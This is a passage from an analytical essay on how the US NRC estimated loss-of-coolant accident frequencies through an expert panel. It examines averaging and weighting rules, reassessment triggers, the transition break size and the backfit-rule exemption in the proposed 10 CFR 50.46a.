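The NRC added mixture results and named the geometric-mean set as the best reflection of the panel's views. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards agreed to publication in March 2005. However, its *Revised Draft NUREG Report "Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies"* (2005) noted that the geometric-mean set was less conservative than the mixture results and that specialists had no agreed method. The committee suggested that the NRC could choose a break size larger than any of the methods gave at a frequency of one in 100,000 years, so that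 it wouldn't matter which method was right.

Brothers defended the geometric mean with an example. Five experts give estimates close to 1 in a million, and a sixth gives 100 in a million. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 in a million, far from what anyone believes, while the geometric mean is 2.25 in a million. Most of the NRC panel's outliers were on the high side, so Brothers thought the geometric mean was closer to the majority's estimates while still reflecting the dissenter's. Brothers also cited a standard textbook that recommends simple averages in general but, for small probabilities, an average on a logarithmic scale, which is equivalent to a geometric mean.

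The same example shows a weakness of the geometric mean when the outlier is low. If the sixth expert says 0.01 in a million, the arithmetic mean is 0.88 and the geometric mean is 0.48, so with the geometric mean, one unusually optimistic expert roughly halves the group's estimate. Brothers accepted that the arithmetic mean is the more cautious choice here.

The underlying disagreement is about what an outlier is. Brothers assumed that the high outlier was an anomaly and argued that the geometric mean would avoid needless costs. That assumption is right if the dissenting expert misunderstood a question. But the dissenter may know about a kind of corrosion that the others have overlooked, and that possibility deserves weight in a field where several failures had surprised the specialists. To estimate how many breaks to expect, someone who gives each of three experts an equal chance of being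 right should use 37 in a million. The geometric mean fairly summarizes what the panel thinks, which is what the NRC said it wanted, but it's a weaker basis for deciding how much protection to require.

The NRC opened the draft to public comment in October 2005, with a deadline of 30 November (*Notice of Availability of Draft Report for Comment*, 2005). Two years later, the question of which result to use was still open. In December 2007, the committee advised basing decisions on all the sensitivity studies together and writing agency-wide guidelines for eliciting and combining expert judgements (Shukla, *Analysis of EDO Response to ACRS Letter on Draft Final NUREG-1829*, 2008). The staff agreed with the advice on decisions and said that guidelines might be useful. The final version kept the geometric-mean results as its summary but recommended no single set for every use. The NRC conceded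 that this put an extra burden on users, but argued that they were best placed to choose.

### Should better experts count for more?

All the NRC's rules gave each expert's answers equal weight. Brothers questioned the assumption behind this, since some panel members were bound to know more about a given pipe than others. The experts could skip questions outside their competence, but any answer they gave counted the same regardless of how well they knew the system.

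Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed the best-known alternative. The organisers ask each expert test questions, ideally from the same field, whose answers only the organisers know. They score the responses on *calibration* (how well the stated probabilities match what turns out to be true) and *information* (how narrow the ranges are). Each expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cut-off. The organisers then use these weights to average the experts' probability distributions.

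An expert's influence depends mostly on calibration, because a few misses are strong evidence against an expert. If an expert's 90 per cent ranges are well calibrated, the chance that five or fewer out of ten will contain the truth is about 1 in 600. An expert with that result would have almost no influence, however narrow the ranges. Information matters mainly for separating experts who are all reasonably well calibrated, and it stops experts from doing well by giving uselessly wide ranges.

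Supporters of performance weighting have compared it with equal weighting across many panels, and it has usually done better, giving narrower ranges without a matching loss of accuracy. Critics reply that these comparisons often judge the weights on the same questions used to set them. The advantage shrinks when some questions are held back for a separate test. Equal weighting is simple, needs no test and gives experts no scores to dispute. Brothers noted that simple averages often do as well as more complicated methods.

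The NRC's training exercise could not have supplied good weights for the panel members' answers, because it asked about things like how many elderly Americans have cataracts, and knowing that is poor evidence of knowing how steel ages. Better test questions might have come from the record of cracks and leaks, but Galyean and another panel member, Bengt Lydell, had compiled one of the databases, so they would have known some of the answers. Even a fair test of this kind would measure skill at judging small leaks, and the NRC most needed help with large breaks that no one had seen.

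Performance weights would not have settled the dispute over averaging either. In the earlier example, the three experts' estimates were 1, 10 and 100 in a million. If the expert who said 100 did badly on the test and received a weight of 10 per cent, while the others received 45 per cent each, the weighted arithmetic mean would still be about 15 in a million, and two-thirds of it would come from the expert with the lowest weight. Equal weights were probably the better choice for the NRC's panel. The case for testing the experts is much stronger in a field where organisers can write many relevant questions whose answers will soon be known.

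### Fix the rule before the answers arrive

The NRC settled on a rule for combining the experts' estimates after it had seen them. It argued for the geometric mean partly on the grounds that the results were close to the panel's median and generally consistent with earlier studies. Nothing suggests that the staff were trying to reach a particular answer, and they published the alternatives. But when analysts choose a rule partly because its results look reasonable, the results will tend to confirm what they already thought was reasonable, and this study was meant to find out whether earlier numbers were wrong.

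If a rule has a reopening clause, the choice of averaging method can decide whether anyone has to act. Suppose the interim value is 10 in a million and the rule must be reopened if a new estimate is more than three times as high. If three experts estimate 1, 10 and 100 in a million, the geometric mean is 10, which leaves the rule in place, while the arithmetic mean is 37, which reopens it. Once everyone knows the three estimates, people debating how to average them are in effect debating whether to reopen the rule.

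A regulator therefore needs to specify the whole calculation in advance. The outcome depends on the type of average, whether the trigger uses the mean or the 95th percentile, how analysts correct for overconfidence, and how they handle experts who answer only some of the questions. In July 2004, the commissioners told the staff that the new break size could be the one with a mean frequency of once in 100,000 years. They specified the mean of the final distribution, but not how to combine the experts' estimates into that distribution.

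The difficulty with deciding early is that no single rule suits every case, as Brothers stressed, and the answers may reveal something nobody planned for, like the confusion over flow from one or both ends of the pipe. Analysts must be free to correct such mistakes, preferably by going back to the experts. They can also publish any number of alternative calculations, provided everyone knows beforehand which one determines whether a reassessment is triggered. A regulator who cannot choose between methods could adapt the committee's 2005 suggestion by listing the acceptable methods before the study begins and reassessing if any of them gives a result above the limit.

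## Comparing the new result with the interim value

After a regulator has decided how to calculate the study's result, it must still decide which results would oblige it to act. A promise to reassess "if the risk turns out to be higher" does not settle this, because two people could read the same study and disagree about whether it met the condition. A usable trigger specifies six things. The table compares them with the wording of the NRC's 2005 proposal, which kept the phrase "significantly increase" from the earlier draft.

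| What to fix | A usable version | The NRC's 2005 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Frequency of breaks of 7 inches or more in pressurised-water reactors | Break frequencies, with no size or reactor type |
| Statistic | Mean, with the experts' answers combined by a named rule | None |
| Margin | More than three times the interim value | "Significantly" |
| Direction | Upwards | Upwards |
| Date | Within six months of the study's final report, and by a stated year at the latest | "Periodically" |
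| Who decides | A named official, who must publish reasons | The NRC |

The NRC settled the direction and, loosely, who decides. It left the rest open.

The panel's results show that the choice of which quantity to compare can determine whether a reassessment is triggered. For small breaks in pressurised-water reactors, the 1990s estimate was about 400 per million years of operation. The 2002 pilot raised the old figures by a factor of two to four, which puts the interim value between 800 and 1,600. The panel's mean was 7,300, at least 4.6 times the interim value, so a trigger set at three times that value would have fired. But the panel's figure included steam generator tubes, which the 1990s estimate did not. Without the tubes, the panel's estimate was 1,900, at most 2.4 times the interim value, and the trigger would not have fired. For large breaks, the panel's mean was well below the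 interim value, however the breaks were counted.

The NRC's looser wording is defensible because a fixed multiple does not distinguish an increase caused by a new kind of corrosion from one caused by a change of method, and a result of 2.9 times the interim value may be more worrying than one of 3.1. But the looser wording lets the agency see the result before deciding whether to reassess, which a trigger is meant to prevent. A numerical trigger can require the regulator to reassess and still let it base its conclusion on the evidence.

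The phrase reappeared nearly twenty years later. Staff slides in the NRC's *Increased Enrichment of Conventional and Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs for Light-Water Reactors* (2025) contain draft rules forbidding a plant to make any change that would "significantly increase LOCA frequencies". The slides also outline a calculation that a plant could use to show that the transition break size suits it. The chance of failure would have to be below one in a million at 80 years, and harsher assumptions about earthquakes and existing flaws could not raise it more than a hundredfold. Since the staff set numerical limits for this calculation, they could evidently have set one for "significantly" too.

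### From break frequencies to a break size

Under the 2005 proposal, an increase in frequencies would have led to a change in a pipe size. The seriousness of an increase therefore depends on how the NRC derived that size from the frequencies.

The agency averaged the experts' answers both geometrically and arithmetically, which gave it ranges of sizes for the once-in-100,000-years break. The table also includes the boiling-water figures and the sizes the agency chose after adjusting upward for what the panel had left out.

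| | Pressurised-water | Boiling-water |
|---|---|---|
| Size from mean frequencies | 4–7 inches | 6–14 inches |
| Size from 95th percentiles | 6–10 inches | 13–20 inches |
| Transition break size | Largest pipe attached to the main loop, typically 10–11 inches inside | Larger of the feedwater and residual heat removal pipes, about 20 inches |

The last step relied on engineering judgement. Stuck valves and blown seals cause more losses of coolant than broken pipes do, but the NRC reasoned that their openings are small enough to fall below the transition size. It also discounted dropped loads, because crews do most heavy lifting when the reactor is shut down and depressurised. It added no inches for either cause and looked for a natural boundary in the pipework. In pressurised-water reactors, the experts thought the main loop much less likely to break than the pipes attached to it, which are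 much narrower and have thinner walls. In boiling-water reactors, the estimated break frequencies dropped sharply beyond 18 to 20 inches, close to the size of the largest attached pipes.

The NRC also considered a smaller size for the cooler pipes that return water to the reactor, where damage should progress more slowly. The experts' answers suggested a smaller size but were not detailed enough to support a specific one, so the agency kept the larger size.

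In a separate earthquake study published in 2008, the staff concluded that shaking would probably cause breaks above the transition size less than once in 100,000 years. Plants recalculated their earthquake hazards after the 2011 Fukushima accident, and the NRC's *White Paper on Continued Applicability of NUREG-1903* repeats the analysis with the new figures. For each site, the staff divided possible earthquakes into bands by strength, multiplied the yearly frequency of each band by the chance that such shaking would break sound pipe, and added up the products. Among 41 sites, the highest total was 3.2 breaks per million years, about a third of the limit. Because the staff used representative values for pipe strength, they still expected each plant to check its own case.

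The chosen transition sizes leave room for break frequencies to rise, but how much depends on the statistic used. For a pressurised-water reactor whose largest attached pipe is 10 inches across, interpolating between the panel's final figures gives a mean frequency of about 0.5 in a million per year for breaks that size or larger. That frequency could rise almost twentyfold before such a break became a once-in-100,000-years event. If the regulator uses the 95th percentile, it could rise about sixfold. If the regulator also averages the experts' estimates arithmetically, there is almost no room, because that method already puts the once-in-100,000-years break at about 10 inches. A threefold increase could therefore leave the transition size amply cautious or make it too small, and the 2005 wording doesn't make clear which calculation would apply.

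The NRC intended part of this margin to give plants "regulatory stability". It expected that, with the larger sizes, later estimates would be less likely to make plants undo their modifications. That is a reasonable aim, since plants are unlikely to invest in a change that the next study may reverse. But the same margin was also supposed to cover earthquakes, errors in the elicitation and causes of failure nobody had thought of, and any part used up by those is no longer available for stability.

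### Reviews every five and ten years

In March 2003 the commissioners adopted Diaz's proposed timetable, telling the staff to re-estimate the frequencies every ten years and to look for new types of failure every five. When Travers reported back in April 2004, he described the five-year review as a check that neither new kinds of damage nor changes in how plants ran had undermined the estimates, but the ten-year re-estimate had become an update "as necessary". This wording means someone must first decide that a re-estimate is needed, whereas the commissioners had required one whatever it was expected to show. Without a new estimate, there may be little to base that decision on. The staff probably still meant to make one, because in the same paper Travers planned to fund computer models for the next estimate "in 10 years".

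Counting from 2004, the first review was due in 2009 and the first re-estimate in 2014. But in 2012 the commissioners let the staff abandon the rule that the frequencies were meant to support, and in 2016 the staff withdrew the accompanying draft guidance. No plant was relying on a transition break size, so the most urgent reason for keeping to the timetable no longer applied. There was still some reason to keep to it, because analysts also use break frequencies in general studies of reactor risk.

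A request for more permissive rules prompted the 2024 and 2025 re-examinations that the NRC now relies on. The industry wants to use uranium fuel enriched above 5 per cent and to leave fuel in the reactor for longer. Fuel that has been in a reactor that long can crumble and escape through burst cladding if the cooling water drains away. The staff revived the transition break size to deal with this, so they needed to know whether the old frequencies still held. According to the NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), the agency has since merged the enrichment proposal into the wider licensing proposal it published in July 2026.

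Reviewing an interim assumption only when someone wants it relaxed is better than never reviewing it, but a poor substitute for reviewing it on a fixed date. If frequencies had risen in 2010, the industry would have had no reason to ask for a new estimate.

### The panel's estimates and the fracture code

The new comparisons use xLPR (Extremely Low Probability of Rupture), a computer code that the NRC's research office developed with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body. The code simulates the life of a single weld many thousands of times. In each run, it draws values for uncertain inputs such as the stress left by welding, models how cracks start and grow, and records any leak or rupture. To get a yearly frequency, analysts take the share of runs that end in a rupture within 80 years and divide it by 80.

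EPRI's *Materials Reliability Program* (2024) applied the code to pressurised-water reactors and got frequencies whose order of magnitude was similar to or lower than the panel's. This agreement depends heavily on plants noticing leaks. The NRC's review of that work, *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2026), gives an example based on the weld where hot water leaves the reactor vessel. With no credit for inspections or leak detection, about one run in 1,000 ended in a rupture. The reviewers allowed for five such welds in a plant, which works out at roughly 60 ruptures per million years, some 300 times the panel's mean for breaks of 14 inches or more. When the analysts assumed that operators would detect a leak of one gallon a minute, no ruptures occurred.

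Finding no ruptures is still consistent with a range of rupture frequencies. The analysts ran about 100,000 simulations in which the code simulated the start of the crack, and none produced a rupture. The 3/N rule, which also applies to reactor-years without a break, puts the 95 per cent upper limit at about 3 in 100,000 over 80 years. That is 0.4 in a million a year for one weld, or 2 in a million for five. Both figures are below the 10 in a million that the NRC used to set the transition break size, but above the panel's mean of 0.20 in a million for breaks of 14 inches or more. If the code represents the physics correctly, the simulations therefore support the transition size better than they support the panel's numbers.

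In 2002, Diaz and the staff had disagreed about whether a pipe leaks before it breaks. EPRI's analysts examined the welds that broke in simulations without inspection or leak monitoring. They were 95 per cent confident that at least 95 per cent of the large breaks would come 19 months or more after a detectable leak. That supports Diaz, at least for the kind of weld and cracking that the code models. In two runs for a different weld, at the outlet of a steam generator, a large break occurred with no detectable leak beforehand. Only one American plant still has that weld unprotected, and its operators must inspect it periodically.

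The NRC also commissioned its own study, *Reexamination of NUREG-1829 Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequency Estimates* (Sallaberry, Brust and colleagues, 2025), which ran the code on the panel's more important base cases for both reactor types. The results were within or below the range that panel members had calculated twenty years earlier. This is a lenient test, because the earlier fracture calculations differed so widely that a new figure could be much higher than the panel's central estimate and still count as agreement. When the NRC reviewed EPRI's work, it acknowledged that the range was large but still accepted a result inside it as sufficient confirmation.

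Sallaberry and colleagues also used the record of cracks and leaks from 2005 to mid-2024, and found frequencies for the larger breaks at least ten times lower than the panel's. They credited better water chemistry, treatments that reduce stress in welds, more inspections and tougher materials.

Like the leak-based estimates of the 1990s, the calculation multiplies the rate of cracks and leaks by the chance that one of them leads to a break. The team used the new record to update only the first factor, and derived the second by dividing the panel's break frequencies by the earlier rate of cracks and leaks. For example, if the panel put the break frequency at 1 in a million a year and the old rate of cracks and leaks was 1 in 1,000 a year, the second factor is 1 in 1,000. If cracks and leaks then become ten times rarer, the calculated break frequency also falls tenfold. The tenfold fall is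 good evidence that pipes are in better condition, but little evidence about whether the panel was right. One member of the team, Bengt Lydell, had also been on the panel.

In April 2026 the NRC accepted EPRI's work as support for plants that want to use the longer-lasting fuel, but only for the main loop pipes of pressurised-water reactors. Any other use needs a separate review.

One estimate in that decision exceeded the NRC staff's limit of 10 in a million a year. Risk studies of fifteen plants with high earthquake hazards had estimated how often an earthquake would break a main pipe. The highest estimate was 8.9 in a million a year for pipes broken directly by shaking, and 12 in a million for pipes that break because their supports fail. The NRC still judged the risk to be low, because the second estimate assumed that a failed support always breaks the pipe and because plants inspect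 the supports. This explanation is plausible, and nobody had promised to act at 10 in a million. But the NRC gave it after seeing the number, and a firm hoping to avoid a reassessment could make the same argument about almost any cautious estimate. A trigger should therefore specify whether a result that rests on a worst-case assumption counts.

### How often a trigger would fire

A regulator can estimate in advance how likely it is that the study's result will exceed the interim value. Suppose it expects the result to follow a normal distribution (for a frequency, the logarithm would be normally distributed) and sets the interim value at the 95th percentile, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. If the regulator has judged its uncertainty correctly, the result has a 5 per cent chance of exceeding the interim value.

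If the true spread is twice as wide, the interim value is only 1.645 ÷ 2 = 0.82 standard deviations above the expected result. The study then has about a 21 per cent chance of exceeding it. This makes the trigger four times as likely to fire, even though the regulator chose the same number and was right about the most likely result.

The table gives the chances for other settings. The last row assumes the regulator expects an error factor of ten and adds a margin, so the trigger fires only if the result is more than three times the interim value.

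| Interim value set at | Chance of firing if the spread is right | Chance if the true spread is twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| 88th percentile | 12% | 28% |
| 95th percentile | 5% | 21% |
| 99th percentile | 1% | 12% |
| 95th percentile, with a threefold margin | 0.8% | 11% |

The more cautious settings depend most on how the regulator judges its own uncertainty. Doubling the spread roughly doubles the chance of firing in the first row but raises it about twelvefold in the third. Overconfidence on this scale is plausible. In the NRC panel's training exercise, the 90 per cent ranges missed the true value 31 per cent of the time. If the true value was above the range in half of those misses, a value that participants placed at the 95th percentile had about a 15 per cent chance of being too low.

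These percentages also provide a check on the regulator's ranges. An agency with twenty such clauses, each set at the 95th percentile and covering an unrelated risk, should expect one to be triggered. If four are triggered, its ranges have probably been too narrow, and it should widen the margins on the interim values whose studies are not finished. A single clause is much less informative, because if it isn't triggered, the interim value may have been well chosen or so high that no plausible result could exceed it.

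### Upward only, or both ways

The NRC's 2005 proposal required the agency to change the transition break size only when new results called for more caution. The agency "would" change it if break frequencies rose significantly, but if new information reduced the uncertainty, it would consider an adjustment and "may" start a rulemaking.

If a regulator adopts a new result only when it is more cautious than the value in force, that value tends to become too high as studies accumulate. Suppose the regulator commissions five studies over the years, each unbiased, with independent errors that have the same standard deviation. After the fifth study, it is using the highest of the five estimates, which on average lies 1.16 standard deviations above the truth. For a frequency with an error factor of ten, the value in force is then typically about five times too high. The average excess is 0.56 standard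 deviations with two studies and 1.54 with ten.

The bias would build up slowly for pipes, because five estimates made ten years apart would span forty years. It also shrinks if the studies share data and tend to have the same errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the excess after five studies falls from 1.16 to 0.82 standard deviations. If the interim value already had a wide margin, later studies would seldom exceed it. The drawback would then be that the original margin stayed in place after the uncertainty that justified it had gone, as happened with the factor of 1.2 for heat from nuclear fuel.

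Selection can also bias the estimate downward. If firms decide when to commission a new study and submit only results that favour them, the regulator sees the lowest of the five, which is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value. The recent work on break frequencies began with a request for more permissive rules, although the NRC's own re-examination provides some protection against this bias. If the duty to revise upward has no fixed timetable, most revisions may in practice be downward.

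The best argument for a one-way trigger is that the two mistakes have different consequences and different advocates. If the interim value is too low, people may bear a risk that nobody has agreed to. If it is too high, firms pay for unnecessary protection. They can be relied on to ask for a relaxation, and they have the money and data to do so, so the regulator doesn't need a duty to grant one. A low result may also reflect what a study left out. The NRC's panel excluded earthquakes and stuck valves, so lower frequencies from such a panel would not by themselves justify a smaller transition size.

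Those who want a two-way trigger can reply that too much caution may itself harm safety, as the NRC argued about very large breaks, and that firms won't necessarily complain about excess caution that costs them nothing. A one-way rule may also make the interim value less cautious from the start. Firms will fight harder to keep the value low if they know it can only get stricter, and a regulator that may never be able to lower it has reason to hesitate before setting it high. Experts may also shade their answers once they realise that only a high estimate will change what the industry must do.

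The bias comes from keeping only the highest result. A regulator can avoid it and still keep an upward duty by pooling all the studies each time a new one arrives. The average of five equally good, independent estimates is unbiased, and its standard deviation is 0.45 times that of a single study. A pooled estimate above the trigger would require a prompt reassessment. One well below the interim value would require the regulator to consider a relaxation and publish its reasons, but on a slower timetable and only after checking that the studies covered the causes the original margin allowed for. The tenfold fall that Sallaberry and colleagues reported would be enough to start such a review but should not settle it, since half of their calculation came from the panel they were checking.

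## Writing the duty to reassess into the rule

When the commissioners ordered fresh estimates in March 2003, they did not say what a plant would have to do if break frequencies had risen. According to the NRC's 2004 account, they wanted to give plants more freedom in how they ran their emergency equipment, such as the order in which it starts, but not to let plants remove any of it. Plants could reverse most such changes, so the omission mattered little at the time. The industry hoped for more, including higher reactor power and fewer of the pressurised tanks that flood the core with water in an accident. After two public meetings showed how far apart the two sides were, the staff asked the commissioners for further instructions.

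On 1 July 2004 the commissioners replied that plants could change their design as well as their operations. Breaks above the transition break size would no longer count among the accidents that set a plant's basic design, although every plant would still need some means of coping with them. As a condition, the NRC was to re-evaluate break frequencies periodically, and the backfit rule would not apply if an increase meant that plants had to restore their original design or compensate in some other way. The staff had a draft of the new rule, 10 CFR 50.46a, ready by 27 July.

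### Why the backfit rule mattered

A backfit is a change that the NRC imposes on a plant it has already licensed. The agency must normally show that the change would substantially increase protection and that the benefit justifies the cost. It can skip this test if the public would otherwise lack "adequate protection", the legal minimum, or if the plant is breaking an existing rule.

Neither exception would help much if break frequencies turned out higher than expected. A plant that had removed a pump with the NRC's permission would be obeying the rules, and a moderate rise in risk might still leave it above the legal minimum for safety. The NRC would then have to pass the cost test.

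Suppose a new study shows that removing the pump raised the chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 a year, ten times the increase that the NRC's 2009 text would have allowed. The plant has 15 years left, so putting the pump back would avoid a 15 in 100,000 chance of core damage. If such an accident would cost $20 billion, avoiding that chance is worth $3 million. If installing a new pump would cost $12 million, the change fails the test and the plant keeps running without the pump. Yet if the NRC had known the true risk at the start, it would have refused permission to remove the pump, whatever the cost to the owner.

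The NRC made a similar argument in 2009. An owner pays for a change at the outset and recovers the money over the plant's remaining life, so the cost of undoing the change includes whatever the owner has yet to recover. Economists would object that this money is already spent whether or not the change is undone. The owner's lost future savings are a real cost, though, and in the example the price of the new pump is enough to decide the matter without counting the unrecovered money or the lost savings.

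The test would let risk build up over time. A plant could add risk in small steps, but the NRC could reverse a step only if doing so brought a substantial improvement that was worth the money. The agency said this did not seem "a justifiable regulatory approach". Under such a rule, a regulator could carry out every promised study, find that the risk had risen, and still be unable to change anything.

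The 2004 draft offered two ways of writing the exemption. One was a clause in the new rule, covering whatever plants had to do after an increase in the transition break size. The other was an amendment to the backfit rule, but it covered only increases that the NRC made through a new regulation, not through an order to an individual plant. The 2009 version included both provisions and extended the second to any change in the break size, however the NRC imposed it.

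### What the NRC promised and what owners had to do

Under the drafts, the NRC would watch the break frequencies and, if necessary, increase the transition break size by regulation or order. Plant owners would then have to repeat their cooling calculations with the new size. If a plant failed the new calculations, its owner would have to change equipment or procedures until it passed.

Owners also had a duty to reassess risk without waiting for the NRC to act. Each had to maintain a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that estimates how often different chains of failures would lead to an accident. The model gives a core damage frequency and a *large early release frequency*, the frequency of accidents that release a lot of radioactive material before people nearby can get away. Owners had to update the model at least once every two refuelling outages, or roughly every three or four years.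 If the changes they had made under the rule now added too much risk, they had to correct the problem, and the backfit rule would not protect them here either.

This second duty was useful for finding problems at a single plant, such as a generator becoming less reliable or the local electricity grid failing more often. In principle it would also reveal a general rise in break frequencies, which are among the model's inputs, but only slowly. For a pressurised-water reactor with a 10-inch transition size, the expert panel's mean frequency for larger breaks was about 0.5 in a million a year. Even if a plant lost all ability to cope with those breaks, its core damage frequency would rise by only 0.5 in a million a year, half the increase the 2009 text allowed. If it lost a tenth of that ability, break frequencies could rise twentyfold before the plant reached the limit.

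The NRC was therefore mainly responsible for responding to a general rise in break frequencies, but the drafts did not bind it to do so. In both the 2004 and 2009 versions, the clause on changing the transition break size covers only what owners must do once the size has gone up. The NRC's commitment to re-evaluate frequencies, and to act if they rose, appears only in the explanation published with the rule. No provision required the agency to commission a study, publish a comparison with the old estimates or give reasons for leaving the size alone.

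Several commenters wanted the NRC to put the limits on added risk in a guidance document instead of the rule. The NRC refused because it could not enforce guidance, but it did not apply the same reasoning to its own commitment to reassess.

That commitment also changed from one version to the next, as did the limits on owners.

| | 2004 draft | 2005 proposal | 2009 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the NRC would increase the size | Break frequencies "significantly increase" | They significantly increase, and the risk from breaks above the transition size becomes unacceptable | They increase, and the risk from breaks above the transition size rises significantly |
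| Plant changes that count towards the risk limit | Those the new rule permits | All changes after the plant adopts the rule | Those made under the new rule |
| Total added risk allowed | "Sufficiently small" | "Small" | "Very small": for existing plants, 1 in a million a year for core damage and 1 in 10 million for a large early release |

From 2005, a rise in break frequencies no longer met the condition unless risk also rose. There is a good argument for this, because risk is what matters, and a slight rise in the frequency of a rare break may make no practical difference to a plant that can still cope with it. But the condition also became harder to check. Anyone can compare two published frequencies, whereas the effect on risk depends on what each plant has changed, and the owners hold most of that information.

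### The 20 per cent condition

The 2004 draft included one numerical condition, but it only required owners to report. If an update to the risk model showed that core damage frequency or large early release frequency had risen cumulatively by 20 per cent or more, the owner had to tell the NRC within 60 days. The report had to set out corrective actions and a timetable, or explain why no action was necessary.

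The draft was unclear about what the 20 per cent referred to. The explanation applied it to the "cumulative differential" frequency, meaning the risk added by changes under the rule. The rule itself left out the word "differential", so an owner could have applied the percentage to the plant's total risk. Suppose a plant has a core damage frequency of 50 in a million a year, of which its changes account for 1 in a million. The owner would have to report an increase of 0.2 in a million if the percentage applied to the added risk, but only an increase of 10 in a million if it applied to the total.

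By 2009 the NRC had dropped the percentage. Owners would report only if the updated model showed that they had exceeded the rule's limits on added risk. They still had 60 days to report, and had to explain the increase and describe any corrective action the rule required. They no longer had the option of explaining why no action was needed.

The new condition is clearer, but it gives less warning. Suppose the added risk at one plant rises from 0.5 to 0.95 in a million. On the first reading of the 2004 draft, the owner would have had to report this 90 per cent increase. Under the 2009 text the owner would not have to report it, because the plant is still just below the limit of 1 in a million. At another plant, the added risk rises from 0.95 to 1.05 in a million. The increase is only 11 per cent, too little to require a report under the 2004 draft, but it takes the plant over the 2009 limit.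 A rule could easily include both conditions, requiring a report after a large rise and action after a breach of the limit.

The NRC already worked this way for errors in cooling calculations. For breaks up to the transition size, the 2009 text required a report within 30 days if corrections changed the calculated peak temperature of the fuel cladding by more than 50°F, even if it stayed well below the limit of 2,200°F. Owners had to add up the corrections regardless of direction, so they had to report one of 30°F upwards and another of 30°F downwards as a 60°F change, even though the calculated temperature ended up the same. That makes sense, because two large errors that cancel are a reason to distrust the calculation. The NRC could have treated its break frequencies similarly and required a published review after a large shift in either direction.

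### Other limits that depended on the frequencies

A change in break frequencies would have affected the limits on plant operation as well as the transition break size. The 2005 proposal prohibited running a plant at power in any condition for which its owner had not shown that it could cope with the largest breaks. Owners objected that breaks of that size were too rare to justify much restriction, and that the ban could reduce or remove the benefit of adopting the rule. In 2009 the NRC proposed to allow operation in those conditions for up to fourteen days in any twelve months.

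The agency chose fourteen days after looking at two existing guidelines. Under the first, events with less than a 1 in 10 million chance of happening in a year are too unlikely to design for. If large breaks happen once in 100,000 years, a plant can be exposed for a hundredth of the year, or about four days, and stay within that guideline. The second, which the NRC uses to judge how long safety equipment can be out of service, gave about eighteen days. The agency acknowledged that neither guideline quite fitted the case, and picked a figure between the two that would leave enough time for maintenance.

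If large breaks turned out to be three times as frequent, the same arithmetic would give benchmarks of just over one day and about six days, and the fourteen-day allowance would exceed both. But the rule's reopening provisions dealt with the transition break size and each plant's added risk, and did not require the NRC to reassess the allowance. A regulator that adopts an interim value needs to keep a list of the other numbers it has derived from that value, and the reopening clause should cover them all.

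### The industry's objections

Almost all the comments on the 2005 proposal came from the industry: six plant operators, four industry organisations and two reactor vendors. The others came from an NRC employee and from a professor of nuclear engineering who wrote about the expert elicitation. People living near the plants had at least as much at stake in the reopening clause as the owners did, but no group representing them commented.

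Commenters thought the exemption from the backfit rule would undermine regulatory stability and could force owners to make changes that cost more than they were worth. Some added that the exemption was unnecessary because plants would still have to cope with the largest break, whatever the transition break size. Others complained that owners who adopted the rule would lose their right of appeal.

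The practical worry was presumably that a new study could force owners to undo an expensive change before it had paid for itself. A group of Westinghouse reactor owners wanted the transition break size to include some margin for future surprises, because the size would be hard to change later. The group thought the proposed size was very conservative, but its own analyses still showed substantial benefits for pressurised-water reactors. Five operators said they would not use the rule, but they blamed the burden of assessing the risk of every later change to the plant, not the chance of having to reverse one.

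The NRC answered that the rule was voluntary, so nobody would lose protection without choosing to, and that owners would know about the exemption before they spent anything. It also cited as a precedent the requirement that plants update their inspection and testing programmes every ten years to match a recent edition of the mechanical engineers' code. The NRC does not treat this as a backfit, partly because owners know about the requirement before they get their licences. The argument is strong because investors can allow for a risk they know about, perhaps by choosing changes that pay for themselves quickly or are cheap to undo. Some owners will also decide against changes with a long payback, which is reasonable when the estimate behind them may not last.

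The NRC also promised that any new regulation changing the transition size would come with an analysis of costs and benefits, published in draft for comment. An owner who received an order instead could ask for a hearing. The agency considered these opportunities to comment or request a hearing equivalent to an appeal, and said it intended to change the size rarely. The promise of an analysis may have reassured owners, but it also weakened the exemption. In the earlier example, the NRC would still calculate that a $12 million pump provides $3 million in safety benefits. It could require the pump anyway, but would have to justify doing so when its own analysis showed that the costs exceeded the benefits.

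Commenters also asked the NRC either to apply the backfit rule or to define how and when it would decide that the transition size was no longer acceptable. The NRC replied that it had tried but "was unable to develop relatively clear" criteria, and noted that no commenter had suggested any. It could still have set a numerical trigger for a formal review and left the outcome open. That would have given owners some of the predictability they wanted and made it harder for the agency to overlook an awkward result.

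### Returning to compliance

The NRC had also asked whether owners should have to stay able to bring their plants back into compliance within a reasonable time if the size increased. Industry groups replied that owners needed plenty of latitude, and the NRC agreed. An owner could make up for the added risk with improvements elsewhere instead of putting the plant back exactly as it was, and if the problem showed up in the owner's risk model, correcting the analysis might be enough.

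Some latitude is sensible, because the best remedy for a higher break frequency may be better leak detection rather than the old pump. But the 2009 text did not require owners to stay ready for a reversal or set a deadline for complying with a larger transition size. An owner could sell the old equipment, let the staff who understood it leave, and then argue that compliance would take many years. Owners have little reason to prepare unless the rule limits how long they can take to comply.

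Owners should be able to correct real mistakes in the analysis rather than rebuild a plant because of them, but allowing corrections carries another risk. An owner facing an expensive repair has a strong incentive to look for mistakes that overstate the danger and much less reason to look for ones that understate it. The 2009 text required risk models to pass a peer review, which offers some protection. A stricter rule could have required an independent reviewer to check any correction that brought a plant back under the limit.

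### The advisory committee's objection

By autumn 2006 the staff had drafted a final rule that, in the NRC's view, addressed nearly all the commenters' concerns. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed it over two days and, on 16 November, recommended against issuing it in that form.

The committee mainly wanted more *defence in depth* for breaks above the transition size, meaning several layers of protection so that safety does not depend on any one of them. If a plant has given up most of its ability to handle a large break, an underestimate of the break frequency is dangerous until somebody discovers and corrects it. Keeping that ability greatly reduces the danger in the meantime, so a slow or badly enforced reassessment under the reopening clause does less harm.

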